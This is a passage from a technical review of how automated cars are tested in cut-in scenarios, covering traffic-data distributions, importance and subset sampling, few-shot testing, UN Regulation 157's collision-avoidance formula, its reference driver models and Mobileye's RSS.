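The heuristic covers the normal cut-ins well. Its 20 cases span the full range of lateral speeds and 83.5% of the range of gaps, while the random draws span 40.5% and 58.7%. The random draws cover more of the range only for the other speeds.

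The severe cases are less convincing. They have very short gaps, such as 2.1 m at almost 145 km/h, but the two cars travel at practically the same speed, so by TTC these cases are less urgent than the normal ones. The likely cause is the regression. In 19 of the 20 cases the two speeds lie almost exactly on a straight line, whereas real drivers scatter around it. That scatter is only about 5% of the variation, but it produces the high closing speeds.

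The severe set is therefore a good test of how a system handles a very short headway but a poor test of how hard it can brake. All 80 cases have a lower closing speed than the example.

#### Congested highways in China

Shi and colleagues used drone recordings of two congested highway sections in China, where the average speed was 33 km/h. Of 3,112 recorded vehicle paths, 563 included a lane change. They counted a lane change as a cut-in only if the driver behind then slowed at an average rate of more than 0.45 m/s², which left 64 cut-ins.

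In a typical case, the ego vehicle travelled at 34 km/h, the cutting-in vehicle was 6 km/h faster and the gap was 5.5 m. None of the four parameters departed significantly from a normal distribution in statistical tests. Shi and colleagues combined them in a multivariate normal distribution, which includes the covariance of each pair, and drew 1,000 cases from it. Each draw gives all four values together, so short gaps tend to occur with faster cutting-in vehicles, as in the recordings.

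In simulation, 53 of the cases (5.3%) counted as risky because the time to collision fell below 2 s at some point. In a machine-learning model trained on the results, the speed difference was the most important of the four parameters, with a weight of 0.83 out of 1, followed by the gap at 0.07.

The 5.3% is better understood as the share of cut-ins in which the ego vehicle has to react than as a measure of an automated car's safety, because the simulated ego vehicle held its initial speed until the cut-in was over. In the one case that Shi and colleagues print in full, the gap is 6.6 m and the closing speed is 1.3 m/s. The TTC drops from 5.2 s to 0.3 s because the ego vehicle does not slow down. Braking at 0.12 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice, would have been enough to avoid a collision.

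Shi and colleagues also conclude that a cut-in becomes highly dangerous when the cutting-in vehicle is 23% slower than the ego vehicle. They get this figure by adding three standard deviations of 0.55 m/s each to the average speed difference in the risky cases, 1.73 m/s. The sum is 3.38 m/s, not the 3.88 m/s they give, so the figure would be 20%. More importantly, the sum is the upper end of the range of speed differences in the risky cases, not the point at which risk begins. In most of those cases the difference was much smaller.

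The lateral speed is also a problem because its sign shows the direction of the lane change, so cut-ins from the left and the right largely cancel out and the average is close to zero. In more than half of the cases drawn from this distribution, the cutting-in vehicle would move sideways at less than 0.2 m/s and take over 17 s to cross a lane. Fitting the absolute speed would have avoided this.

In *Research on Testing and Evaluation of ADAS Systems in Lane Change Cut-in Scenarios*, Song, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reduced their recordings much further. They discarded 60% of the scenario elements after checking which were related to risk, then used a clustering algorithm to group the remaining data into five typical test scenarios. Five tests are few enough to run on a real track, but the centre of a cluster is by design an ordinary case, so this method tends to miss extreme cases.

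### What counts as reasonably foreseeable?

Recorded traffic does not show where a parameter range should end. The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations wants automated vehicles to cause no injuries or deaths in crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents scenario-based testing as one way to achieve this. A crash is preventable if a good driver could have avoided it. How often such situations occur determines whether it is foreseeable, and so limits the parameter ranges.

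JAMA defines foreseeable events as those that people can normally anticipate from past cases, the circumstances or expert knowledge. This definition is too vague to yield a number, so in practice engineers cut off the distribution at some small probability. Wang and colleagues explain that the cut-off varies with the risk people accept and with exposure, which is how often the situation occurs in real traffic.

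Shi and colleagues set the limits at three standard deviations on either side of the average, a common rule in statistics. In a normal distribution, about one value in 740 is below the lower limit. Suppose a car drives 15,000 km a year and meets a cut-in within 10 m every 98 km, as in the German recordings. It would encounter a gap below the limit about once every five years. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would encounter more than 50 a day, so a manufacturer might foresee cut-ins that an individual driver would not.

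The rule can also produce impossible values. For two cars at the same speed, Shi and colleagues' range of gaps begins at −0.9 m, which means the cars would overlap.

No single body sets the cut-off. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), of the Dutch research institute TNO, note in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that the United Nations' working party describes the steps of an assessment but supplies no methods or tools for them. The manufacturer has to identify the foreseeable collisions, support its choice with statistics and convince the approval authority.

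Carmakers therefore have considerable influence over the standard they must meet, particularly when their association publishes the ranges, as JAMA does for cut-ins on Japanese highways. An authority can reject the argument, but it needs its own traffic data to do so with confidence.

Governments can at least decide which scenarios must be on the list. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, discusses official lists of functional scenarios and the European and United Nations work on a limited set of "essential" ones. It also stresses feedback from vehicles already on the road. JAMA similarly expects the foreseeable range to grow as manufacturers learn from unanticipated incidents.

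### Gaps in the data

Because dangerous cut-ins are rare, a short recording may contain none. If a certain kind occurs once in 1,000 cut-ins, a sample of 64 has a 6% chance of containing one. A distribution fitted to the sample still assigns such cases a probability, but that probability comes from the shape of the curve, not from observation. A statistical test on 64 values can show that a normal distribution fits the middle of the data, but it leaves the extremes, which matter most for safety, largely untested. ISO 34502 has an annex on whether traffic data are sufficient for setting parameter ranges.

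Generating dangerous cases directly avoids relying on the extremes of a fitted curve. In Zeng and colleagues' method, a language model turns a description of a scenario into a formal specification, and a program then changes an existing traffic scene as little as possible to meet it. For a cut-in, the program first moves the cutting-in vehicle while the ego vehicle does not react, then works out the ego vehicle's response. If it adjusted both at once, the requirement that the ego vehicle stay safe could move the other car away and cancel the cut-in. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. The method shows that a dangerous cut-in is possible and avoidable, but not how often it happens.

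Data from one country or traffic condition may not suit another. In Shi and colleagues' distribution, the example case would be more than seven standard deviations from the average speed difference, so it would not count as foreseeable. But UDV's recordings showed that large speed differences are common on German motorways. *Comparison of Japanese and German data for internationally harmonized automated driving safety* (2022) compares cut-ins on Japanese and German expressways to establish which parts of a standard can be the same worldwide and which each country has to set for itself.

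Several organisations maintain scenario databases, usually for a single region and in their own formats. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that connect these databases through a common interface, so that a tester can search them all at once. The projects also aim to measure how well the selected scenarios cover the conditions a system is designed for. Combining databases would help with regional differences, but it would not add dangerous cases that none of them contains.

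The catalogue's basic scenarios also involve only two interacting vehicles, so they leave out the driver behind, who is at risk if the automated vehicle brakes hard. Including a following vehicle adds at least two parameters, its speed and distance, and testing ten values of each would multiply the number of concrete scenarios by 100.

JAMA treats some of these cases as sequences of events. In one, the vehicle ahead brakes, the ego vehicle swerves to avoid it, and a third vehicle cuts into the space the ego vehicle was heading for. This extends the method to more realistic traffic, but someone still has to think of each sequence, and the 58 combinations no longer guarantee a complete list.

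## How are the dangerous cases found and weighted?

Drawing test cases at random from recorded traffic has the same drawback as driving at random, because almost all of them are harmless. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, give the number of random runs needed to measure a crash probability p:

n = (z / β)² · (1 − p) / p

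Here β is the relative error the tester accepts, and z depends on the confidence level. With an error of 20% and a confidence of 80%, n is about 41 / p, so the tester needs enough runs to produce about 41 crashes. If one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, that takes about 41 million runs.

Testing only the worst cases produces crashes quickly but gives no crash rate. Zhao and colleagues object that these tests ignore how likely each case is, which can make comparing two designs unfair. For example, a car that fails only in a cut-in that occurs once a century would look as bad as one that fails every week.

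### Importance sampling

Importance sampling produces many crashes and still gives the right crash rate. The tester draws cases from a distribution that favours dangerous ones, then weights each crash by the ratio of the case's real probability to its probability in the test. If a case is 50 times as likely in the test as on the road, each crash in it counts as a fiftieth of a crash.

Suppose a tester sorts cut-ins by gap and runs 1,000 simulations. The numbers in the table are invented.

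| Gap | Share in real traffic | Share in the test | Weight of a crash | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 10–30 m | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Over 30 m | 89% | 10% | 8.9 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted crashes add up to 2.0, so the estimated crash rate is 2 per 1,000 cut-ins. Without the weights, the 54 crashes would give a rate 27 times as high. Random draws from real traffic would have produced only about two crashes in 1,000 runs, too few for a reliable estimate.

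The table also shows how the method can go wrong. A single crash at a gap over 30 m would raise the estimate from 2 to almost 11 per 1,000. If the tester had left out the medium gaps, the estimate would have been 1 per 1,000, and the tester could not have detected the mistake from the results. The shifted distribution therefore has to include every kind of cut-in that could end in a crash.

In general, if f is the real distribution, f* the shifted one and I(x) equals 1 when case x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n runs is

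p ≈ (1 / n) · Σ I(x) · f(x) / f*(x)

The ideal f* would contain only the cases that crash, in their real proportions. Every crash would then have the same weight, equal to the crash rate, so a single run would be enough to find that rate. But the tester would already need to know the crash rate to construct this f*. Zhao and colleagues approximate it with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, moves f* towards the cases that crashed, and repeats.

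### The Michigan studies

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, believed they were the first to use these techniques to evaluate the safety of automated cars. Their data came from 98 cars in and around Ann Arbor, equipped to measure the distance to other vehicles and to lane markings. They found 403,581 lane changes ahead of these cars and modeled only the 173,692 in which the car behind was closing the gap.

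The model describes each cut-in by the cutting-in vehicle's speed, the gap and the TTC when the vehicle's centre crosses the lane marking. It uses the reciprocals of the gap and the TTC, so dangerous cut-ins lie in the thin upper tail of each distribution, and shifting the distribution can make them more frequent. The simulated ego vehicle had adaptive cruise control and emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo.

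Measuring the ego vehicle's crash rate with random cut-ins would have taken 47.1 million miles of driving. Importance sampling needed 4,020 simulated miles, about 11,700 times fewer. The reduction was 18,600-fold for injuries and 2,770-fold for conflicts. A conflict was defined roughly as the ego vehicle coming within 9 m of the cutting-in vehicle's rear.

Only part of that gain comes from the sampling. For conflicts, the sampling cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from not simulating the 7.6 miles that a car drives, on average, between one such lane change and the next.

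For crashes, the sampling itself achieves much more. In *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) compared methods by the number of simulations alone. The original method needed 12,320 on average, compared with 55 million for random sampling. They reduced this to 7,840 by fitting the tail of each distribution separately, because a single curve fitted to all the data mainly follows the harmless majority. Their simulated car crashed in 0.74 of every million closing lane changes, or about once in 10 million miles.

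### Letting the search find the danger

Later methods rely less on fitted formulas. In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2021), De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, mostly at TNO, first run 10,000 random simulations. They pick the 200 with the lowest TTC, so nobody has to guess in advance which cut-ins will be difficult. They then place a small bell curve around each of these and draw the next 10,000 cases from the curves. The weights correct the result as before.

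Subset simulation goes further by approaching the crashes in steps. Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, start with 20,000 random cut-ins and keep the most dangerous 5%. From these they generate 10,000 similar cases, keep the most dangerous 10%, and repeat. Multiplying the shares kept gives the probability that a random cut-in is at least as dangerous as the cases that remain. After five selections and 60,000 simulations, that probability is 5 in a million. A random sample of the same size would probably contain no cases this dangerous.

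They measure danger by the share of the available braking that the ego vehicle would have needed. Once a crash occurs, they use the collision speed instead, so the search continues towards more serious crashes. This lets them estimate serious and critical injuries from the same run. Their traffic model, built from 12,443 recorded cut-ins, describes each cut-in with 15 numbers, including how its forward and sideways movement changes over time.

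The method gave injury probabilities similar to those from 193 million random simulations, using over 1,000 times fewer samples. The check required weakening the system under test by limiting its sight to 30 m, because the unimpaired version failed so rarely that random testing would have needed billions of runs. The cases also came only from the part of the traffic model with the most collisions. The comparison therefore supports the method, but the probabilities do not apply to cut-ins in general.

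### Testing with very few runs

Thousands of runs are practical in simulation but not on a test track. In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) study how much can be learned about a crash rate from 5, 10 or 20 tests. They describe the cut-in with two numbers at the moment of the lane change, the gap (up to 90 m) and its rate of change (−20 to +10 m/s, negative when the ego vehicle is closing). Their example case has a gap of 20 m and a rate of −11.1 m/s. A lorry at 50 km/h ahead of a car at 130 km/h would fall just outside the range, at −22.2 m/s.

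Li and colleagues use four versions of a standard driver model, from cautious to aggressive, as surrogate models that stand in for the car under test. They calculate which cut-ins each version would crash in, then place the tests on a plane defined by the gap and the gap's rate of change. Each test represents all the cut-ins closer to it than to any other test, and is weighted by how often those cut-ins occur in real traffic.

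For each surrogate, the error is the difference between the crash rate that these few tests would give and the surrogate's true crash rate. An optimisation program moves the tests to reduce the largest of these errors. It also penalises any test that represents cut-ins with very different outcomes. As a result, a few tests cover the large harmless region and most lie where the surrogates disagree.

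The table compares the average error of the method with that of random tests and of tests spread evenly over the plane, each repeated 100 times. The errors are in crashes per 1,000 cut-ins.

| Number of tests | Random | Evenly spread | Few-shot method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7 | 3.74 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 8.61 | 2.83 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 6.05 | 1.71 | 0.85 |

Li and colleagues give the tested car's true crash rate as 0.3 per 1,000, which is almost certainly a misprint for 3 per 1,000. At 0.3 per 1,000, even the smallest error would be almost three times the rate, and the 500 random tests in the first row would have had only a one-in-seven chance of producing any crash. The published errors and variances match four crashes and a true rate of 3 per 1,000.

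On that reading, the few-shot method has an average error of 37% with five tests and 28% with 20. Random testing would need roughly 2,600 tests to match the few-shot method's accuracy with 20.

Much of this accuracy comes from the surrogates. Their crash rates range from 0.46 to 4.9 per 1,000, and the midpoint, 2.7, is about 11% below the true rate before any testing. The tested car was also another version of the driver model used for the surrogates. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when engineers already know roughly how the car behaves, but not how well it would work on an unfamiliar system.

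### Comparing cut-ins with other scenarios

A crash rate per cut-in does not show how much cut-ins matter compared with other dangers. In the method of de Gelder and colleagues, the risk of a scenario is

risk = exposure × severity × controllability

Exposure here means occurrences per hour of driving. Severity is the probability that an occurrence ends in at least a moderate injury if no driver steps in. Controllability is the share of these injuries that remains when a driver is ready to take over, so a high value means the driver can prevent few of them.

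The exposure data come from 63 hours of driving, in which 20 people each drove a 50 km route six times. The simulated system was an adaptive cruise control whose driver took over after a collision warning, with an average reaction time of 0.92 s. The table gives the expected injuries per million hours. The last column, derived from the study's figures, leaves out the driver.

| Scenario | Occurrences per hour | Injuries with a driver ready | Injuries without a driver |
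|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 5.7 | 230 |
| Cut-in | 4.7 | 17.5 | About 18 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.0008 | 98 |

With a driver ready to intervene, the cut-in is the most dangerous of the three scenarios, at about one injury in 57,000 hours. Without the driver, the order reverses, because the driver prevents almost all injuries in the other two scenarios but almost none in cut-ins. The cut-in therefore ranks first because a supervising driver can do little to prevent injuries in it, and it would not necessarily be the greatest risk for an automated system. A system designed to drive without supervision would also brake better than this cruise control in all three scenarios.

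Limiting the ego vehicle's braking to 3 m/s² raised the risk from a braking vehicle ahead about 50-fold, while the risk in cut-ins stayed at the same order of magnitude. Dangerous cut-ins in the model apparently leave so little time that stronger braking hardly helps.

The severity figures may be unreliable because the injury formula is printed with speeds in m/s but was probably meant for km/h. With m/s, it gives a 0.14% chance of at least a moderate injury when the cars collide at a closing speed of 10 km/h and only 0.5% at 100 km/h. With km/h, the second figure would be 16%. If the calculation used m/s, the ranking depends mostly on how often the cars collide and little on how hard they hit.

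### When the traffic model is wrong

All these methods depend on the exposure model, which is an estimate of how often each kind of cut-in occurs in real traffic. In the importance sampling example, if short gaps made up 2% of cut-ins instead of 1%, the estimated crash rate would rise from 2 to 3 per 1,000, even though the simulation results would not change.

The error can be much larger. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) builds two exposure models from the same 2,916 cut-ins on German highways. One places a small bell curve around each recorded cut-in. The other uses a neural network to reshape a single bell curve until it matches the recordings. With the same simulated driver, the first model gave a crash probability about 40 times as high as the second.

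It is unclear which model is right. The neural network predicted ordinary cut-ins better. For extreme cut-ins, where the crashes occur, the bell curves did better with less than 40% of the data, and the two models did about equally well with more. Both models gave lower crash probabilities as the data grew. With few recordings, the bell curves have to be wider, so they assign more probability to dangerous cut-ins that nobody has recorded.

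More simulations would not settle the question. Repeated runs with the bell-curve model and all the data gave almost the same result. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) had already observed in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* that the random choice of test cases adds little to the total uncertainty. So a method that cuts the number of runs 1,000-fold can produce a precise answer that is wrong by a factor of 40.

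Cut-ins did not occur at a constant average rate in the Dutch recordings, and de Gelder and colleagues suggest that the rate depends on the road, the driver and the time of day. Their data came from a single route in daylight and good weather.

Automated cars may not encounter the same cut-ins as human drivers on the same road. In the data of Alhuraish and colleagues, 58.9% of cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars left a gap of 5 to 10 m, compared with 37.4% ahead of human drivers. An exposure model based on the human drivers would underweight these cut-ins by a factor of about 1.6 and overweight those with gaps under 5 m, which were rarer ahead of Waymo's cars, by about the same factor.

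Testers can correct such errors by recalculating the weights, without repeating the runs, because the outcome of each simulated cut-in stays the same. This works only if the original test covered the cases that turn out to be more common.

### What the search can miss

A description with only two or three numbers can be the same for an easy cut-in and a hard one. Suppose two cars both reach the lane intrusion point 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle with the closing speed of the example, one moving sideways at 0.5 m/s and the other at 2.0 m/s. Li and colleagues' two numbers are identical in both cases, but if the ego vehicle starts braking one second after the first sideways movement, it must brake at 1.8 m/s² for the slow mover and 4.0 m/s² for the fast one.

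The Michigan model has a similar gap because it starts when the cutting-in vehicle's centre crosses the marking. In the example that is 1.75 s after the drift begins, so the simulation can't show the benefit of braking earlier. Both models also hold the cutting-in vehicle's speed constant, so they can't represent a driver who cuts in and then brakes, as in the Waymo case. Gyllenhammar and colleagues' 15 numbers can represent both the drift and the braking, but a model with more numbers needs more recordings to cover every combination, and extreme combinations are the rarest.

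A search that concentrates on one system's failures can also miss another's. In the Michigan study, the search for crashes shifted the distribution of TTC but barely changed that of the gap, because the simulated car's emergency braking depended on TTC. A car whose radar loses vehicles at short range might fail mainly at short gaps with a long TTC, and the same test set would contain few such cases. Testers can repeat the search for each car in simulation, but regulators who want to run the same few track tests on every car have to rely on surrogates that may share none of a new system's weaknesses.

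Generating scenes without searching for a particular system's failures avoids this problem. Zeng and colleagues' method edits traffic scenes to match a formal description. It produced valid cut-ins in 52% of attempts on one public collection of scenes and 69% on another, compared with 38% and 63% for a conventional method that they tuned by hand for each type of scenario. Driving software based on machine learning failed more often on the generated scenes than on the originals.

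The scenes are not extreme, however. In all 284 valid scenes, which include braking vehicles as well as cut-ins, the ego vehicle could avoid a collision by braking at no more than 2.0 m/s², compared with 3.1 m/s² in the example. Any failure is therefore easy to attribute to the software, but harder cut-ins go untested unless the tester tightens the description.

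## Which cut-ins must an automated car avoid?

No car can avoid a much slower vehicle that swerves in just ahead of it, so regulators must decide in which cut-ins an automated car has to avoid a crash and in which a crash is excusable. The United Nations does this with a formula in paragraph 5.2.5.2 of Regulation No. 157. An annex to the regulation adds two reference driver models, whose results sometimes differ from the formula's and from each other's.

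### The approval rule

The rule applies to a cutting-in vehicle that is slower than the ego vehicle and holds its speed. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before the lane intrusion point. The automated lane keeping system (ALKS) must then avoid a collision if, at the lane intrusion point,

TTC > Δv / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where Δv is the closing speed. The formula describes a car that carries on at the same speed for 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 0.35 · Δv before the braking and by Δv² / (2 × 6) during it. Adding the two and dividing by Δv gives the right-hand side.

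In the example case, the TTC limit is 11.1 / 12 + 0.35, or 1.28 s, which corresponds to a gap of 14.2 m. The actual TTC is 1.8 s and the gap is 20 m, both above the limit, so the ego vehicle has to avoid the crash. A car that behaved as the formula assumes would avoid it with 5.8 m to spare.

The car has less than the full 0.35 s before it must brake, because the formula leaves out the time braking takes to build up. At a jerk of 12.65 m/s³, the build-up adds about as much distance as a 0.24 s delay, which leaves 0.11 s. A car that brakes no harder than this must therefore have almost decided to brake by the lane intrusion point, and it has the 0.72 s of visible movement to make that decision.

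This condition exempts very abrupt cut-ins. The cutting-in vehicle in the example has to move 1.15 m from the middle of its lane to reach the lane intrusion point, which takes less than 0.72 s if it moves sideways faster than 1.6 m/s. A cut-in that starts closer to the marking can be exempt at a lower sideways speed. At 1.0 m/s, it is exempt if the vehicle's tyre starts less than 0.42 m from the marking.

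The limit is the same for slow cut-ins. At a lateral speed of 0.5 m/s, it is still 14.2 m, even though the ego vehicle has twice as much warning as in the example.

### Where the formula came from

Germany explained its reasons for the cut-in requirement to the United Nations' working party on automated vehicles in February 2020. The terms of the formula were still unsettled at that session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS: Motivation of Cut-In Requirements* (2020), a page on a website that collects regulatory documents. In September, the international carmakers' association OICA presented amendments that included a clarification of "anticipated TTC" (time to collision) in the cut-in requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2020). TTC falls by one second every second while the speeds stay constant, so a limit on it must specify when it is measured. Under the current text, it is measured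 at the lane intrusion point.

The larger disagreement was over how to decide which crashes are preventable. Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020), in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems. Raising the level of ambition*, describe the competing proposals from the viewpoint of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Japan wanted to use a model of an attentive human driver, based on recorded traffic. Industry proposed a more complex driver model, calibrated until its simulated crash rate came close to the real rate on German motorways. An automated system would be safe enough if it crashed less often than this model across all the simulations, so no individual cut-in would be classed as preventable or unpreventable.

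Ciuffo and colleagues found industry's approach suitable for measuring the effect of automated cars afterwards, but objected that neither the calibration nor the choice of scenarios was transparent. They also criticised the Japanese model because it lacked validation and did not account for what modern sensors and brakes can do. The formula in the regulation, which they call the German model, gave results similar to the Japanese model's in their simulations.

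At the September session, Germany proposed raising the original 60 km/h limit to 130 km/h. Switzerland opposed the proposal, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it. The formula stayed the same when the higher limit took effect in 2023, although it now had to cover much higher closing speeds. For a lorry at 50 km/h ahead of a car at 130 km/h, it gives a time to collision of 2.2 s, or a gap of 49 m.

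### The Japanese driver model

The annex to Regulation No. 157 calls the Japanese proposal "performance model 1". The driver in this model can only brake. Once the other car has left the 0.375 m wandering zone and the 0.4 s of perception described earlier have passed, the driver judges the situation dangerous if TTC is below 2 s. Braking starts 0.75 s later and takes 0.6 s to reach 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². Once the cars fully overlap sideways, the driver can brake at 0.85 g.

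The table applies these steps to the example case and to the same cut-in with a gap of 14.5 m at the lane intrusion point.

| Step | Example case (20 m) | Shorter gap (14.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement starts | 0 s, gap 32.8 m | 0 s, gap 27.3 m |
| Car leaves the 0.375 m zone | 0.38 s, gap 28.6 m | 0.38 s, gap 23.1 m |
| Perception complete | 0.78 s, gap 24.2 m | 0.78 s, gap 18.7 m |
| Danger recognised (TTC below 2 s) | 0.95 s, gap 22.2 m | 0.78 s, gap 18.7 m |
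| Braking starts | 1.70 s, gap 13.9 m | 1.53 s, gap 10.3 m |
| Full braking | 2.30 s, gap 7.7 m | 2.13 s, gap 4.1 m |
| Outcome | Equal speeds at 3.46 s, 2.5 m left | Crash at 2.77 s, closing speed 14 km/h |

In the example case, the driver perceives the cut-in after 0.78 s, but TTC is still 2.2 s, so the driver waits another 0.17 s before the 0.75 s delay begins. Without this wait, the car would have 4.5 m to spare instead of 2.5 m. Ciuffo and colleagues' version of the model also slows the car gently during the delay, at 0.4 m/s², as if the driver had lifted off the accelerator. That would leave about 3.5 m to spare in the example.

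Because of the 2 s threshold, the driver does nothing until the gap has shrunk to 22.2 m, so the same 2.5 m remains for any initial gap above about 18 m. By the same calculation, waiting until 2 s is too late at closing speeds above about 52 km/h, and the driver crashes however far ahead the other vehicle moves in.

Suppose a lorry pulls out at 50 km/h, 60 m ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h. The car's driver does not brake until the gap is 44 m, but needs 56 m to avoid a collision, and hits the lorry at a closing speed of 47 km/h. The approval formula requires an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) to avoid this crash, because the time to collision of 2.7 s is above the limit of 2.2 s. A threshold that works in a traffic jam is therefore a poor guide to what is preventable at 130 km/h.

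### When the formula and the driver disagree

At 14.5 m, the TTC at the lane intrusion point is 1.31 s, just above the limit of 1.28 s, so the formula requires the ALKS to avoid a collision that the Japanese driver has. The driver brakes harder than the formula assumes, which shortens the distance it needs by 2.2 m. But it starts braking at almost the same moment as in the formula and takes 0.6 s to reach full force, whereas the formula assumes full braking at once. This adds 3.5 m, so the driver needs 1.3 m more than the formula allows. With the gentle slowing in Ciuffo and colleagues' version, the driver would fall only 5 cm short of avoiding the crash.

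The comparison depends on the cutting-in car's lateral speed, because the driver model reacts to the car's drift, while the formula applies only from the lane intrusion point. For the example's closing speed, the table gives the shortest gap at that point for which each predicts no crash.

| Lateral speed | Warning before the lane intrusion point | Formula | Japanese driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
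| 0.5 m/s | 2.30 s | 14.2 m | 6.9 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.15 s | 14.2 m | 15.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.77 s | 14.2 m | 18.4 m |

The formula is stricter than the driver model at lateral speeds above about 0.87 m/s and less strict below that.

The formula determines the outcome of the 14.5 m case in an approval. The pass and fail criteria for track tests come solely from paragraphs 5 to 7 of the regulation, which include the formula but not the driver models. The annex with the models describes them as guidance and adds that an ALKS may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. The same annex states that the models determine when an ALKS has to avoid a collision, so its wording is not entirely consistent. But a manufacturer could hardly use a guidance model to excuse a crash that a numbered requirement forbids.

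The driver model matters more where the formula does not apply. If a car drifts into the lane at 0.5 m/s and leaves a 10 m gap, the formula does not require the ALKS to avoid a crash, but the driver in the Japanese model would avoid it. Paragraph 5.1.1 forbids an ALKS to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and an authority can use the model as evidence that this collision was preventable. On this reading, an ALKS has to meet whichever standard is stricter.

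### The fuzzy safety model

The second reference driver, the fuzzy safety model, anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the danger. The name comes from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A gap can therefore be 40% dangerous, whereas the Japanese driver treats it as either dangerous or not.

The model first makes a lateral check. The other vehicle must be ahead, slower and moving towards the ego vehicle's path, and it must arrive there before the ego vehicle has passed it completely:

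lateral distance / lateral speed < (gap + length of both cars) / Δv + 0.1 s

In the example, the cars are 1.7 m apart sideways when the drift begins, so the other car needs 1.7 s to reach the ego vehicle's path. If both cars are 4.5 m long, the right-hand side is 3.9 s, so the check finds a risk immediately. The check has no 0.375 m zone. If the other car drifted at less than 0.44 m/s, the model would not brake, because it would predict that the ego vehicle would get past in time.

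A longitudinal check follows, with two measures that each run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The proactive measure, PFS, covers the possibility that the other driver brakes hard after cutting in. It uses two distances:

d_safe = v_e · τ + v_e² / (2 × 4) − v_c² / (2 × 7) + 2 m

d_unsafe = v_e · τ + v_e² / (2 × 6) − v_c² / (2 × 7)

Here v_e is the ego vehicle's speed, v_c is the cutting-in vehicle's speed and τ is the reaction time of 0.75 s. The numbers 4 and 6 are the ego vehicle's comfortable and maximum deceleration in m/s², 7 is the cutting-in vehicle's maximum deceleration, and 2 m is the space left when both have stopped. PFS is 0 when the gap minus 2 m is above d_safe, 1 when it is below d_unsafe, and changes linearly in between.

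The critical measure, CFS, covers the case in which the other vehicle holds its speed. If the ego vehicle is not yet braking, the distances are

d_safe = Δv · τ + Δv² / (2 × 4)

d_unsafe = Δv · τ + Δv² / (2 × 6)

and CFS rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks from the first to the second. If the ego vehicle is already braking, the model takes this into account by estimating its speed 0.75 s later, but credits it with no more than 4 m/s².

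The two measures determine how hard the driver brakes:

- If CFS is above 0, the deceleration is 4 + 2 · CFS, so it lies between 4 and 6 m/s².
- If CFS is 0, the deceleration is 4 · PFS, so it is at most 4 m/s².

The braking starts after the reaction time and builds up at 12.65 m/s³.

In the example, PFS is 1 at any gap below 93 m and falls to 0 at 149 m. If the car cut in 120 m ahead, PFS would be about 0.5 and the driver would brake at 2.1 m/s². CFS is 0 at gaps above 23.8 m and 1 below 18.6 m. When the drift begins, the gap is 32.8 m, so PFS is 1, CFS is 0 and the driver decides to brake at 4 m/s². It starts braking 0.75 s later and ends up about 7 m behind the other car. It needs only about half the braking of the Japanese driver because it starts almost a second earlier.

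At a gap of 14.5 m, CFS reaches 0.94 before the braking starts. The modelled driver first aims to brake at almost 6 m/s², settles at about 4 m/s² and has almost 2 m to spare. The model would avoid a crash at gaps down to roughly 9 m. These figures assume that the cutting-in vehicle moves sideways at 1.0 m/s from the start. A real car builds up its sideways speed gradually, so the model would have less advance warning.

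The Joint Research Centre has published the software for this model, so anyone can check a cut-in with it. One formula printed in the regulation appears to contain an error. When the ego vehicle is about to match the other car's speed, the formula divides by the ego vehicle's acceleration, which is negative during braking, so the resulting distance is negative. The calculation makes sense only if the sign is ignored.

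### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* instead starts from the question of who is to blame. The company, which develops automated driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a set of precise rules for keeping a safe distance, recognising a dangerous situation and responding to it. If each party's duties are defined, the one that neglected them is responsible for the crash.

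The safe following distance covers a worse case than Althoff and Lösch's formula does, because the follower accelerates as hard as it can for its whole response time and only then brakes:

d = v_r · ρ + a · ρ² / 2 + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the response time, a is the rear vehicle's maximum acceleration, b is its minimum braking and B is the front vehicle's maximum braking. Mobileye leaves industry and regulators to set ρ, a, b and B. In their simulations, Ciuffo and colleagues used a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s². With these values, and the same braking for both vehicles, the safe distance in the example is 113 m.

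In this model, a situation is dangerous only when the gap and the sideways distance are both too small, because a car in the next lane may be close without being in the way. A driver who cuts in at an unsafe distance has acted wrongly, but Mobileye still expects the car behind to try to end the danger quickly by braking moderately.

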